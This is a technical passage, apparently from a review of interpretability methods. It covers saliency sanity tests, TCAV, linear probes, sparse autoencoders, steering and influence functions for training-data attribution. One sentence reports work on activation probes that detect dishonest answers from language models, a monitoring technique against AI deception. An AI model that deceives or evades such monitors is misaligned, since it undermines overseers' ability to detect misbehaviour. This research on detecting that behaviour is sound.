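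Several methods can also disagree when one of them is right. *When Explanations Lie*, a notebook that Kirscher wrote for an educational challenge at MICCAI, a conference on medical imaging, gives a clear example. Kirscher added a bright square to chest X-rays of children, in the top left corner for pneumonia and the bottom right for healthy lungs. A network trained on these images was right about every marked test image but only 67.1% of unmarked ones. Always answering "pneumonia" would have scored about 62.5%. For one marked image, Kirscher measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the square:

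| Method | Share of attribution on the square |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% |
| Plain gradient | 26% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM gave it about the same share of the attribution as a uniform map would. Someone who compared only these five maps would have to guess which to believe. Kirscher resolved this by painting both corners grey and running the network again. The predicted probability of pneumonia fell from almost 100% to 40%.

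Disagreement between methods is still a useful warning that the explanation depends on the choice of method, but agreement doesn't mean the explanation is reliable. A better rule would be to turn the explanation into a prediction about the model, such as "without this square, the diagnosis will change", and test it. Kirscher's own checklist nevertheless includes comparing several methods, and one of his exercises suggests that agreement between them is more informative than one attractive map.

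### Lessons built around the failure test

In his notes for a University of Wisconsin course, also called *Saliency Maps* (April 2026), Kris Sankaran states before introducing any method that a map should reflect the trained model and not simply the structure of the image. He then presents the scrambling tests as *negative controls*, a term from experimental science for set-ups that deliberately contain no signal. Students get step-by-step instructions, code to run the tests, and exercises such as explaining why the scrambling starts at the top layer. Molnar covers the same tests in one paragraph near the end of his chapter.

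Sankaran's example is more instructive than he seems to realise. He scrambles a network that recognises a cockatoo, in steps, and compares the integrated gradients maps before and after. The rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.55 after the first step, and he writes that the correlations "drop off". But they then stay between 0.50 and 0.53, even after he has scrambled all the convolutional layers. His code discards the signs of the scores, and he has already warned students that, for some methods, the sizes alone can reflect the image instead of the model. A teacher could ask the class whether the map passes this test.

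His formula for integrated gradients also omits the multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. This changes the answer to his true-or-false exercise on whether the method gives the same map as the plain gradient for a linear model. The statement is true under his formula but false under the standard one, which his code uses.

Kirscher's notebook is also organised around tests. Students run five methods on the same planted flaw, so they don't dismiss any method on reputation alone. The scrambling tests are less useful because the notebook applies them only to the plain gradient, which was already known to pass. When the network's weights are random, the correlation with the original map is 0.04, as expected. Students would learn more by adding guided backpropagation to the notebook and checking whether it fails the tests on these X-rays.

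## How do concept activation vectors lead to probing?

A saliency map can show which part of a picture a network is sensitive to, but it doesn't identify the concept the network is responding to. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measured how much this matters by training networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of them wrong. They tested each network on photographs without captions to work out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Then they showed saliency maps to 50 people, who could tell which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

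Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets the user choose the concept to test. Li teaches it in *Detecting Concepts*, chapter 29 of Molnar's book. TCAV begins the same way as *probing*, which researchers now use widely on language models.

### From photographs to a score

To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst does the following:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
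2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length one, is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction of $v$.
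5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

In symbols, $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class $k$. Step 4 gives the *conceptual sensitivity*:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k\left(f_l(x) + \epsilon v\right) - h_k\left(f_l(x)\right)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k\left(f_l(x)\right) \cdot v$$

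Step 5 gives the TCAV score, where $X_k$ is the set of zebra photographs:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose the layer has two units, the CAV for stripes is (1, 0), and there are three zebra photographs:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | Yes |
| (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 | No |

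The TCAV score is 2/3. It depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so values of 0.001, 0.001 and −100 would also give 2/3, even though a step towards stripes would then cut the average zebra score sharply. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities instead, which gives 0.43 for the table and about −33 for the altered numbers.

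Li overlooks this when he describes TCAV as showing that a zebra classifier is "more sensitive" to dots than to stripes. A higher TCAV score for dots can't show that, because dots might raise the zebra score very slightly in every photograph while stripes raise it a lot in most of them.

### Repeating the test with random photographs

Any two sets of photographs will produce a boundary, so even a "concept" made of random photographs has a CAV. Such a concept can also get an extreme score. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so nearly every direction scores exactly 0 or 1.

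Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Li recommends at least 10 random sets and compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on one random set against another. The scores of these random CAVs should also average about 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

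In Li's example, "striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test for zebras and "dotted" fails. He leaves out the usual correction for multiple tests because he has only a few random sets, but the need for a correction depends on the number of concepts tested. With three irrelevant concepts, independent tests and a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%.

The test can also miss a flaw in the striped photographs, because only the random photographs change between runs. If all the striped photographs happen to show animals, the CAV may partly represent "animal" and still pass the test every time.

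### What the books teach about concepts

Li names four limits of TCAV: it may do badly on shallow networks, labelled examples can be expensive, abstract concepts such as happiness need more data, and it has rarely been applied to text or tables. The warning about shallow networks is probably too broad, because Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers recognised colours well at every layer, although objects and people became easier to recognise in later ones.

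Other textbooks mainly present TCAV as a remedy for the shortcomings of pixel scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), another open textbook, motivates it with questions such as whether the concept "glass" mattered to a prediction. Packt's *Understanding TCAV intuitively* begins with the problem that deep networks use low-level features that people can't interpret.

Thampi's Manning book teaches network dissection instead, which matches single units to labelled areas of images. A CAV needs labels only for whole images and can combine all the units in a layer. If a network represents "striped" weakly across 20 units, a CAV may separate striped images perfectly even though no single unit qualifies as a stripe detector. Network dissection also doesn't measure a unit's effect on the output, so a unit that matches "dog" may play no part in recognising dogs.

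### What does the vector stand for?

Li's list omits the most serious criticisms of CAVs. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network to recognise, among other things, striped triangles. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, only stripes and triangles got high TCAV scores for that class, but when triangles were the only red shapes, red got a high score too. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, a problem Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*.

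They consider the score for red misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. The network can therefore recognise striped triangles without red, but red might still raise its score. Recolouring the red triangles blue and comparing the scores would have tested this directly.

The choice of examples is also a problem. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random images as the negative set, and 60–75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which shouldn't affect a diagnosis, reached 80–90%, so a doctor would get clearer vectors for these features than for the medical concepts.

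TCAV can also give different results at different layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, classifiers could identify stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, yet TCAV indicated that stripes favoured the class "tiger" at a late layer and made no difference at earlier ones. A ReLU shows why a direction in one layer may have no exact equivalent in the next. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at zero, so no single change to the output matches adding 1 to the input in both cases.

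Complete contradictions were rare. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split on the direction of influence, to 1, for full agreement. The average was 0.87 on ImageNet and 0.84 on the generated shapes. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether related concepts have similar CAVs and whether a CAV depends on where the concept appears in the image. Li also suggests trying several layers but doesn't warn that the results may conflict.

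### The same classifier on a language model

A *linear probe* is the classifier from step 3, usually trained to output a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is an activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The vector $w$, scaled to length one, is a CAV. *Activations as Features* (2025) explains that researchers use linear probes because they hope networks represent concepts as directions. Kim and colleagues were already probing when they used the accuracy of their classifiers to estimate where a network learns each concept.

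A language model has a separate activation vector for every token, so the analyst has to combine them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) compare probes that use the last token, the average over tokens, the maximum, or a weighted sum. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, for a future in which developers have many examples of normal behaviour but very few of misbehaviour. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives improved the best probes by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model.

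Probing leaves out steps 4 and 5, so it can find information that the model's output doesn't depend on. Suppose a model's output equals the activation of its first unit, while its second unit records whether the text is in French. A probe can detect French perfectly from the second unit. But the gradient of the output is (1, 0) and the direction for French is (0, 1), so the output's sensitivity to French is zero.

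Schut's *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025) treats finding a concept and verifying that it influences behaviour as separate stages. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation inside a trained language model. Removing internal features that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's output clearly changed the score in three of four settings, apparently without changing the model's answers. The way the features were selected partly guarantees this result, but the result does confirm that a probe can rely on parts of the network that the output doesn't depend on.

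### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because of what it learned itself. In a layer with 4,000 units, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 training examples. Testing on held-out examples reveals simple memorisation, but it may not reveal that a probe has memorised individual words. If the probe has learned that "run" is a verb, it will label it correctly in new sentences too.

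A *control task* measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, which stays the same in every sentence, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe with 95% accuracy on verbs and 92% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 3 points, and gives weaker evidence about the model than a probe with 90% and 60%, which has a selectivity of 30.

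Another check is to try detecting the concept without the language model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect 500 concepts at each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Linear probes averaged 0.940, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Another language model wrote the texts, and Wu and colleagues say the word counts exploit statistical biases in such writing. A classifier could therefore achieve most of what the probes did on this test without looking inside the Gemma models.

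### Steering along a direction

Researchers can also test a direction by moving the activations along it while the model writes, which is known as *steering*:

$$a' = a + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. TCAV's sensitivity is the rate at which a class score changes with $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is close to zero, so steering makes the same kind of change with a much larger $\alpha$.

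Wu and colleagues had a language model give each steered answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Their comparison included *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. *Difference in means* subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

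| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but the worst in the table for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the first unit's activation is $c + n$ and the second's is $n$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first unit, so its direction is (1, 0), which difference in means would find. Steering with the probe therefore also lowers the second unit's activation, which the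 concept doesn't affect.

The same example produces a false result in TCAV. Suppose the class score is $-n$, which has nothing to do with the concept. Its gradient is (0, −1) for every input, and the CAV is (1, −1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the sensitivity is always about 0.71 and the TCAV score is 1. Repeating the test with random sets wouldn't reveal the error, because the classifier would find nearly the same direction each time. TCAV shows that the output responds to a direction, but an analyst needs separate evidence that the direction represents the concept.

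### Probes against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, so it might pick up concepts that a probe trained on limited data would miss. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on up to 128 features from a sparse autoencoder and compared them with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. The autoencoder's features gave no consistent advantage when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

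Their results also show how much depends on the opponent:

| Comparison | Tasks won by the autoencoder's features |
|---|---|
| Both methods use only the last token | 2.2% |
| The autoencoder probe uses all tokens, the ordinary one only the last | 19.6% |
| Both methods may use all tokens | 8.7% |

Someone who had run only the middle comparison might have reported a promising new method. One feature also identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but much less accurately in French (0.64). Kantamneni and colleagues present the study as one data point about sparse autoencoders rather than a final judgment on the approach.

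Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the *AxBench* result on steering. They labelled the autoencoder's features by matching them to users' post tags on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On several sites, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes relatively little compute and scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better. The comparison favours the autoencoder, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also say *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept.

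Later work hasn't shown that sparse autoencoders are clearly better at detection. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that probes on raw activations detected laughter, emotion and accent with scores above 0.99, and that probes on the autoencoder's features had similar scores from the eighth layer on. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders, a related type of network, with the model's own units. The transcoders did better mainly at detecting particular pairs of words, and the units already averaged 0.988.

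The speech study also repeats an old problem with CAVs. All its examples of a Welsh accent came from one speaker, and all its examples of a New Zealand accent came from another. A probe for "Welsh" could therefore reach a near-perfect score by recognising the Welsh speaker's voice, whether it used raw activations or an autoencoder's features.

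## How do influence functions lead to training-data attribution?

The flaw in the accent probes came from the recordings used to train them. Most textbook methods can't trace a fault to the training data, because they take the trained model as given and vary its inputs. *Explanation by example* uses whole cases instead of features, and one form of it traces a model's predictions to its training data.

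The books teach three forms, which answer different questions about the apartment model:

- A *prototype* is a real case that represents a dataset well. A handful of prototypes shows what typical apartments look like, and an analyst can choose them without any model.
- A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would lead to a different prediction, such as a price of €320,000. Dandl and Molnar introduce the idea with a sip of hot coffee, without which the drinker wouldn't have burned their tongue.
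- An *influential instance* is a training case whose removal would change the model considerably. It answers the question of which apartments in the training data led to this price.

Packt's *Example-based methods* compares these methods to the way people explain a new concept with familiar examples, and says they assume that similar past cases can explain a prediction. This assumption suits prototypes but is misleading for influential instances. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs, even though the network represented the dogs and the fish very differently.

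### Deleting one example

The exact way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models. Molnar does this in his chapter *Influential Instances* with a random forest that predicts penguins' sex. He trains the forest once on all 222 penguins in the training data, then 222 more times, leaving out a different penguin each time. Removing the most influential penguin changes the predicted probability of "female" by 1.2 percentage points on average.

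A table of influential penguins is hard to learn from, so Molnar fits a short decision tree to the influence scores. The tree shows that penguins with deep bills were the most influential. He doesn't report how well the tree fits the scores, which should be reported for any surrogate model. A random forest also varies from one training run to the next, so some of the 1.2 points may be due to chance. Retraining the forest a few times on the full data would show how much.

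Lee (2022) says in her lecture slides that retraining a model without each example in turn is practical when training is fast and the dataset isn't too large. Molnar calculates that this would take almost three years for 1,000 examples and a model that takes a day to train. He still expects the method to work for large neural networks in ten years, because computers keep improving. This seems unlikely for language models, since the number of retrainings grows with the data. Exact scores for the 5 million sentences sampled in a recent experiment on small language models would have required training 5 million new models.

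### The influence function as a shortcut

Koh and Liang avoid retraining by asking what would happen if an example's weight changed very slightly. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Give one example $z$ an extra weight of $\epsilon$, and the best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\bigl[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\bigr]$$

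Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's weight, which is the same as deleting it. The slope is zero at the new minimum, as it was at the old one. Approximating the slope near $\hat\theta$ by a straight line gives the change in the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]^{-1} \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a tiny $\epsilon$, the second term in the brackets hardly matters, so Koh and Liang drop it. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test case then gives the *influence function*:

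$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

From right to left, the gradient of the training loss gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian determines how far that pull would move them, given all the other examples. The gradient of the test loss measures how much that movement affects the test prediction. Deleting $z$ changes the test loss by about $-I/n$.

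Estimating a mean shows how good the approximation is. The data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss is $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$, so the estimate is 1. The gradient for the 4 is $1 - 4 = -3$ and the Hessian is 1. The estimated effect of deleting the 4 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{1}\cdot(-3) = -0.75$$

The mean actually falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The gap comes from the dropped term. The 4 supplies a quarter of the curvature, so deleting it lowers the Hessian from 1 to 0.75, and dividing −0.75 by this new Hessian gives the true change of −1. With $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers the error is 0.1%.

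Estimating the change in test loss from the change in parameters adds another error. If the test value is 2, the gradient of its loss is −1, and the estimated rise in the loss is $(-1)(-0.75) = 0.75$. The actual loss rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The estimate is too low partly because it ignores the curvature of the test loss.

Deleting several examples at once makes the errors larger:

| Deleted | Actual change in the mean | Sum of the estimates |
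|---|---|---|
| The 4 | −1 | −0.75 |
| One 0 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Two 0s | +1 | +0.5 |
| All three 0s | +3 | +0.75 |

Each zero looks unimportant because the other two support the same answer. The same can happen with web text that repeats a fact many times. Koh and Liang left the influence of whole groups, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

### The formula in Molnar's chapter

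Molnar derives the same formula and explains its parts well, but he never applies it. His only worked example uses a random forest, and he notes that influence functions don't work for tree-based models. Readers therefore never see the formula's estimates compared with the actual results of retraining.

He also slips when explaining the deletion formula. He says the new parameters are the old ones *minus* the scaled gradient of the deleted example's loss, "because we want to decrease the loss". Subtracting it would move the mean from 1 to 1.75, towards the number being deleted. His formula is right and gives 0.25.

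Molnar warns that the estimate can be wrong because it relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss. That is only part of the reason, because the estimate for the mean is off by a quarter even though the loss there is exactly quadratic. He adds that Koh and Liang found a close match in some examples, but that a close match isn't guaranteed in others. He cites none of the later work on the estimate's failures in deep networks, though much of it came out years before his third edition.

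Sign conventions differ between papers, which can also confuse a reader who moves on from the chapter. In Koh and Liang's formula, a training example that helps the prediction gets a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example.

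### What worked on small models

Koh and Liang's most convincing application used a simple model, a logistic regression trained on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four children left in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The problem wasn't obvious from the coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature for being a child.

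Checking the emails with the highest influence scores also uncovered wrong labels in a spam dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss. Molnar relies on this result when he tells readers to check influential cases first, but it too comes from logistic regression.

The evidence for neural networks was weaker. Koh and Liang compared estimates with retraining for the 100 most influential training images in a handwritten-digit network with only 2,616 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.86. After each deletion, they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again, so the new network was likely to stay close to the old one.

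### Why deep networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. In a direction with almost no curvature, the inverse Hessian is huge, so a small error in the gradient can dominate the score. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

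The usual repair is *damping*, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This keeps the estimated changes from becoming too large, but it also alters what they approximate. For the mean, a damping of 0.5 shrinks the estimated change from −0.75 to $-0.75/1.5 = -0.5$. Deleting the 4 and refitting with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$ for moving away from 1 gives 0.4, a change of −0.6. The damped estimate is much closer to this than to the change of −1 from plain deletion.

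*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) developed this point for neural networks. It argued that the formula approximates how a network would change if someone raised its loss on one example while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to what they were. That is reasonable to want to know, but it differs from how the network would have turned out if the example had never been in the data. This difference also limits what Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 shows, because their retraining began from the old weights.

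### Reaching language models

The Hessian is also far too large to compute for a big network. One layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has about 2.4 million weights, and its part of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries. The *K-FAC* method replaces this part with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Together they have about 10 million entries and are easy to invert. K-FAC is only an approximation, because it treats the layers separately and assumes that the inputs and gradients are unrelated.

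In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK, a different method from the same year, compresses each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients, and averages the scores over several trained models. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in training on the scores, but few people can afford to train a large language model several times.

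This work is called *training-data attribution*, the tracing of a model's behaviour to the training examples that shaped it. The target can be the test loss, but the same formula works for any output with a gradient, including the score of a linear probe. *Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) uses a target based on a concept, because scores based on the loss tend to find examples that share generic concepts with the test text instead of the trait under study. The concept-based target found that trait more directly.

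### A controlled test

A training example can get a high influence score because it shares some feature with the test text other than the one being studied. Earlier studies of language models didn't clearly isolate the property they were tracing. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) isolated a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, by filtering out every training sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences.

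For each test, they ranked training sentences by influence on a correct sentence minus influence on an incorrect one. The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that have the property, for the best of three influence methods and for BM25, a standard keyword search. The models had trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Property | Example | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
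| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
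| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

The keyword search scored much higher than the other methods on reflexive pronouns because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so it just looks for "himself". It never uses the model, so even a score of 100% can't show what the model learned. The test also partly explains its low score on facts. Subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves only the name of the answer to search for, and the search did much better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

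Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the training sentences counted as misses for grammar were still related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could well have helped the model with "the boy hurt himself", even though it contains no reflexive pronoun.

For facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. Single mentions are far more common in the data, so they may have shaped the model's guesses. But 22% of the top sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", had no finite verb. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They call such results indirectly relevant, but this one looks more like an artefact of the method.

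It is also unclear how often a fact has identifiable source sentences. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the data. The filter surely missed some sentences, but the model may also have inferred many facts from other text, and those facts may not be traceable to any one sentence.

Studies of larger models raise similar doubts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues (2025) on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document supporting the fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that keyword search was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving passages that state a fact, although TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model's predictions. In the controlled test, K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts,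 while ignoring the curvature altogether consistently did worst. That test used one model design and one training run per dataset, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

### What counts as success

These results partly conflict because researchers measure success in different ways:

| Test | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The predicted and actual effect of deleting one example | Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect |
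| Linear datamodeling score | The predicted and actual ranking of models trained on random subsets of the data | Errors in the size of the effects |
| Retrieval | The top-ranked examples and those that state the fact | Examples that matter without stating it |
| Filtered retraining | Behaviour with and without a whole kind of example | Which of the removed examples mattered |

The linear datamodeling score, which became popular with TRAK, avoids some of the noise by changing many examples at once. However, it checks only whether the predictions are ranked correctly, so it can miss errors in their size. For example, the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 4 is 1. For subsets of two numbers, the influence estimates predict means of 0.5 and 1.5, while the actual means are 0 and 2. The ranking is perfect, although every predicted change is half the true one. Such estimates are good enough for choosing training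 data, but not for paying writers according to their contribution.

Retrieval tests make it easiest to mistake plausibility for faithfulness, because a passage that states the fact looks like the right answer whether or not the model learned from it. Retraining is the better check, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions this way, which is nearly eight months on a single GPU.

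Without such a check, someone can pick the method that gives the answer they want. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this risk for claims about whose data influenced a model, and notes that a single type of method may give an incomplete view. A company disputing a copyright claim, for example, would have a reason to choose a method that shows the claimant's data had little influence.

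### What a textbook reader still needs

Someone who has worked through Molnar's chapter can read the central formula in Sindlinger and colleagues' paper, which is the formula he derives, with the sign reversed. They also know why deletion is the natural standard and why it takes so much computation.

They would still need to learn how K-FAC and random projections make the calculation possible, and how damping affects what the result means. They would also need to learn the evaluation methods, of which Molnar's chapter mentions only Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining. A sensible next step is *Lecture 22* (2024) from the University of Pennsylvania's course on trustworthy machine learning. It follows on from LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, and covers influence functions and datamodels, which predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Its reading list includes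 TRAK.

Molnar's chapter leaves out the most useful exercise, which is to fit a logistic regression to the 222 penguins, calculate the influence of each one, and then retrain without each one to see how far off the estimates are. Repeating this with a small neural network and several random seeds would show how much of the effect measured by retraining is due to chance.

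## Do the textbook methods work on language models?

Influence functions work on language models because any text has a loss with a gradient. Input attributions are harder to transfer. For the apartment model, the table of data defines the features, the prediction and the values that can replace a missing feature. For a transformer that writes text, the analyst has to choose all three, and each choice changes the explanation.

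### Tokens, words or whole sections

Language models receive text as tokens, which make awkward features. Molnar's Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. "Krusty" becomes " Kr" and "usty", and a separate score for "usty" isn't useful. He suggests grouping such tokens and switching them on and off together.

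Grouping can change the total attribution as well as how it is displayed. Suppose a model's output is 1 if the prompt contains " Kr", "usty" and "burger", and 0 otherwise. If the three are separate features, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two halves of the name total 2/3. If the analyst groups the halves into one feature, the name gets 1/2. The name's share therefore depends on how many pieces the software cuts it into, even if the model uses it in the same way.

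Larger units of text are often more sensible features. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains the risk scores that a language model gives to companies' annual disclosures, and treats the text under each heading as one feature. These disclosures average about 13.5 pages but only five headings. The result can't show which sentence under a heading mattered, although an analyst could repeat the procedure within the most important section.

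### Which output to explain

Molnar treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens it could write next. For the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token is "No", with a probability of about 36%. The analyst picks that token and explains its log probability.

An answer of several tokens has a log probability too, which is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

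Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens. In the shap package's documentation, *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* applies this idea. It fixes the output "They love their vodka!" and measures how the nationality named in the input affects the probability of "vodka".

This score measures the wording of an answer rather than its meaning. If deleting a word from the prompt makes the model write "It isn't" instead of "No", the log probability of "No" falls sharply even though the answer means the same thing. Each word's probability also depends on the earlier words of the answer. Once the model has written "Palm", the word "Beach" is likely whatever the prompt contained, so the score attributes little of "Beach" to the prompt.

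Contrasting two tokens avoids some of this vagueness. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model wrote one token instead of a specific alternative. In one case, the prompt forbids commas and a small model writes one anyway. They attribute the difference between the scores for "," and " and" to the words of the prompt. According to the research Molnar draws on, people usually ask this kind of "why this *instead of* that" question.

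### What counts as a missing word

The books fill a gap in a table with a value from another row. Text has no such standard replacement, and different software uses different ones:

| Treatment of "loved" | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| Delete it | I really this amazing film |
| Replace it with dots | I really ... this amazing film |
| Replace it with a special mask symbol | I really (mask) this amazing film |
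| Replace it with another word | I really hated this amazing film |

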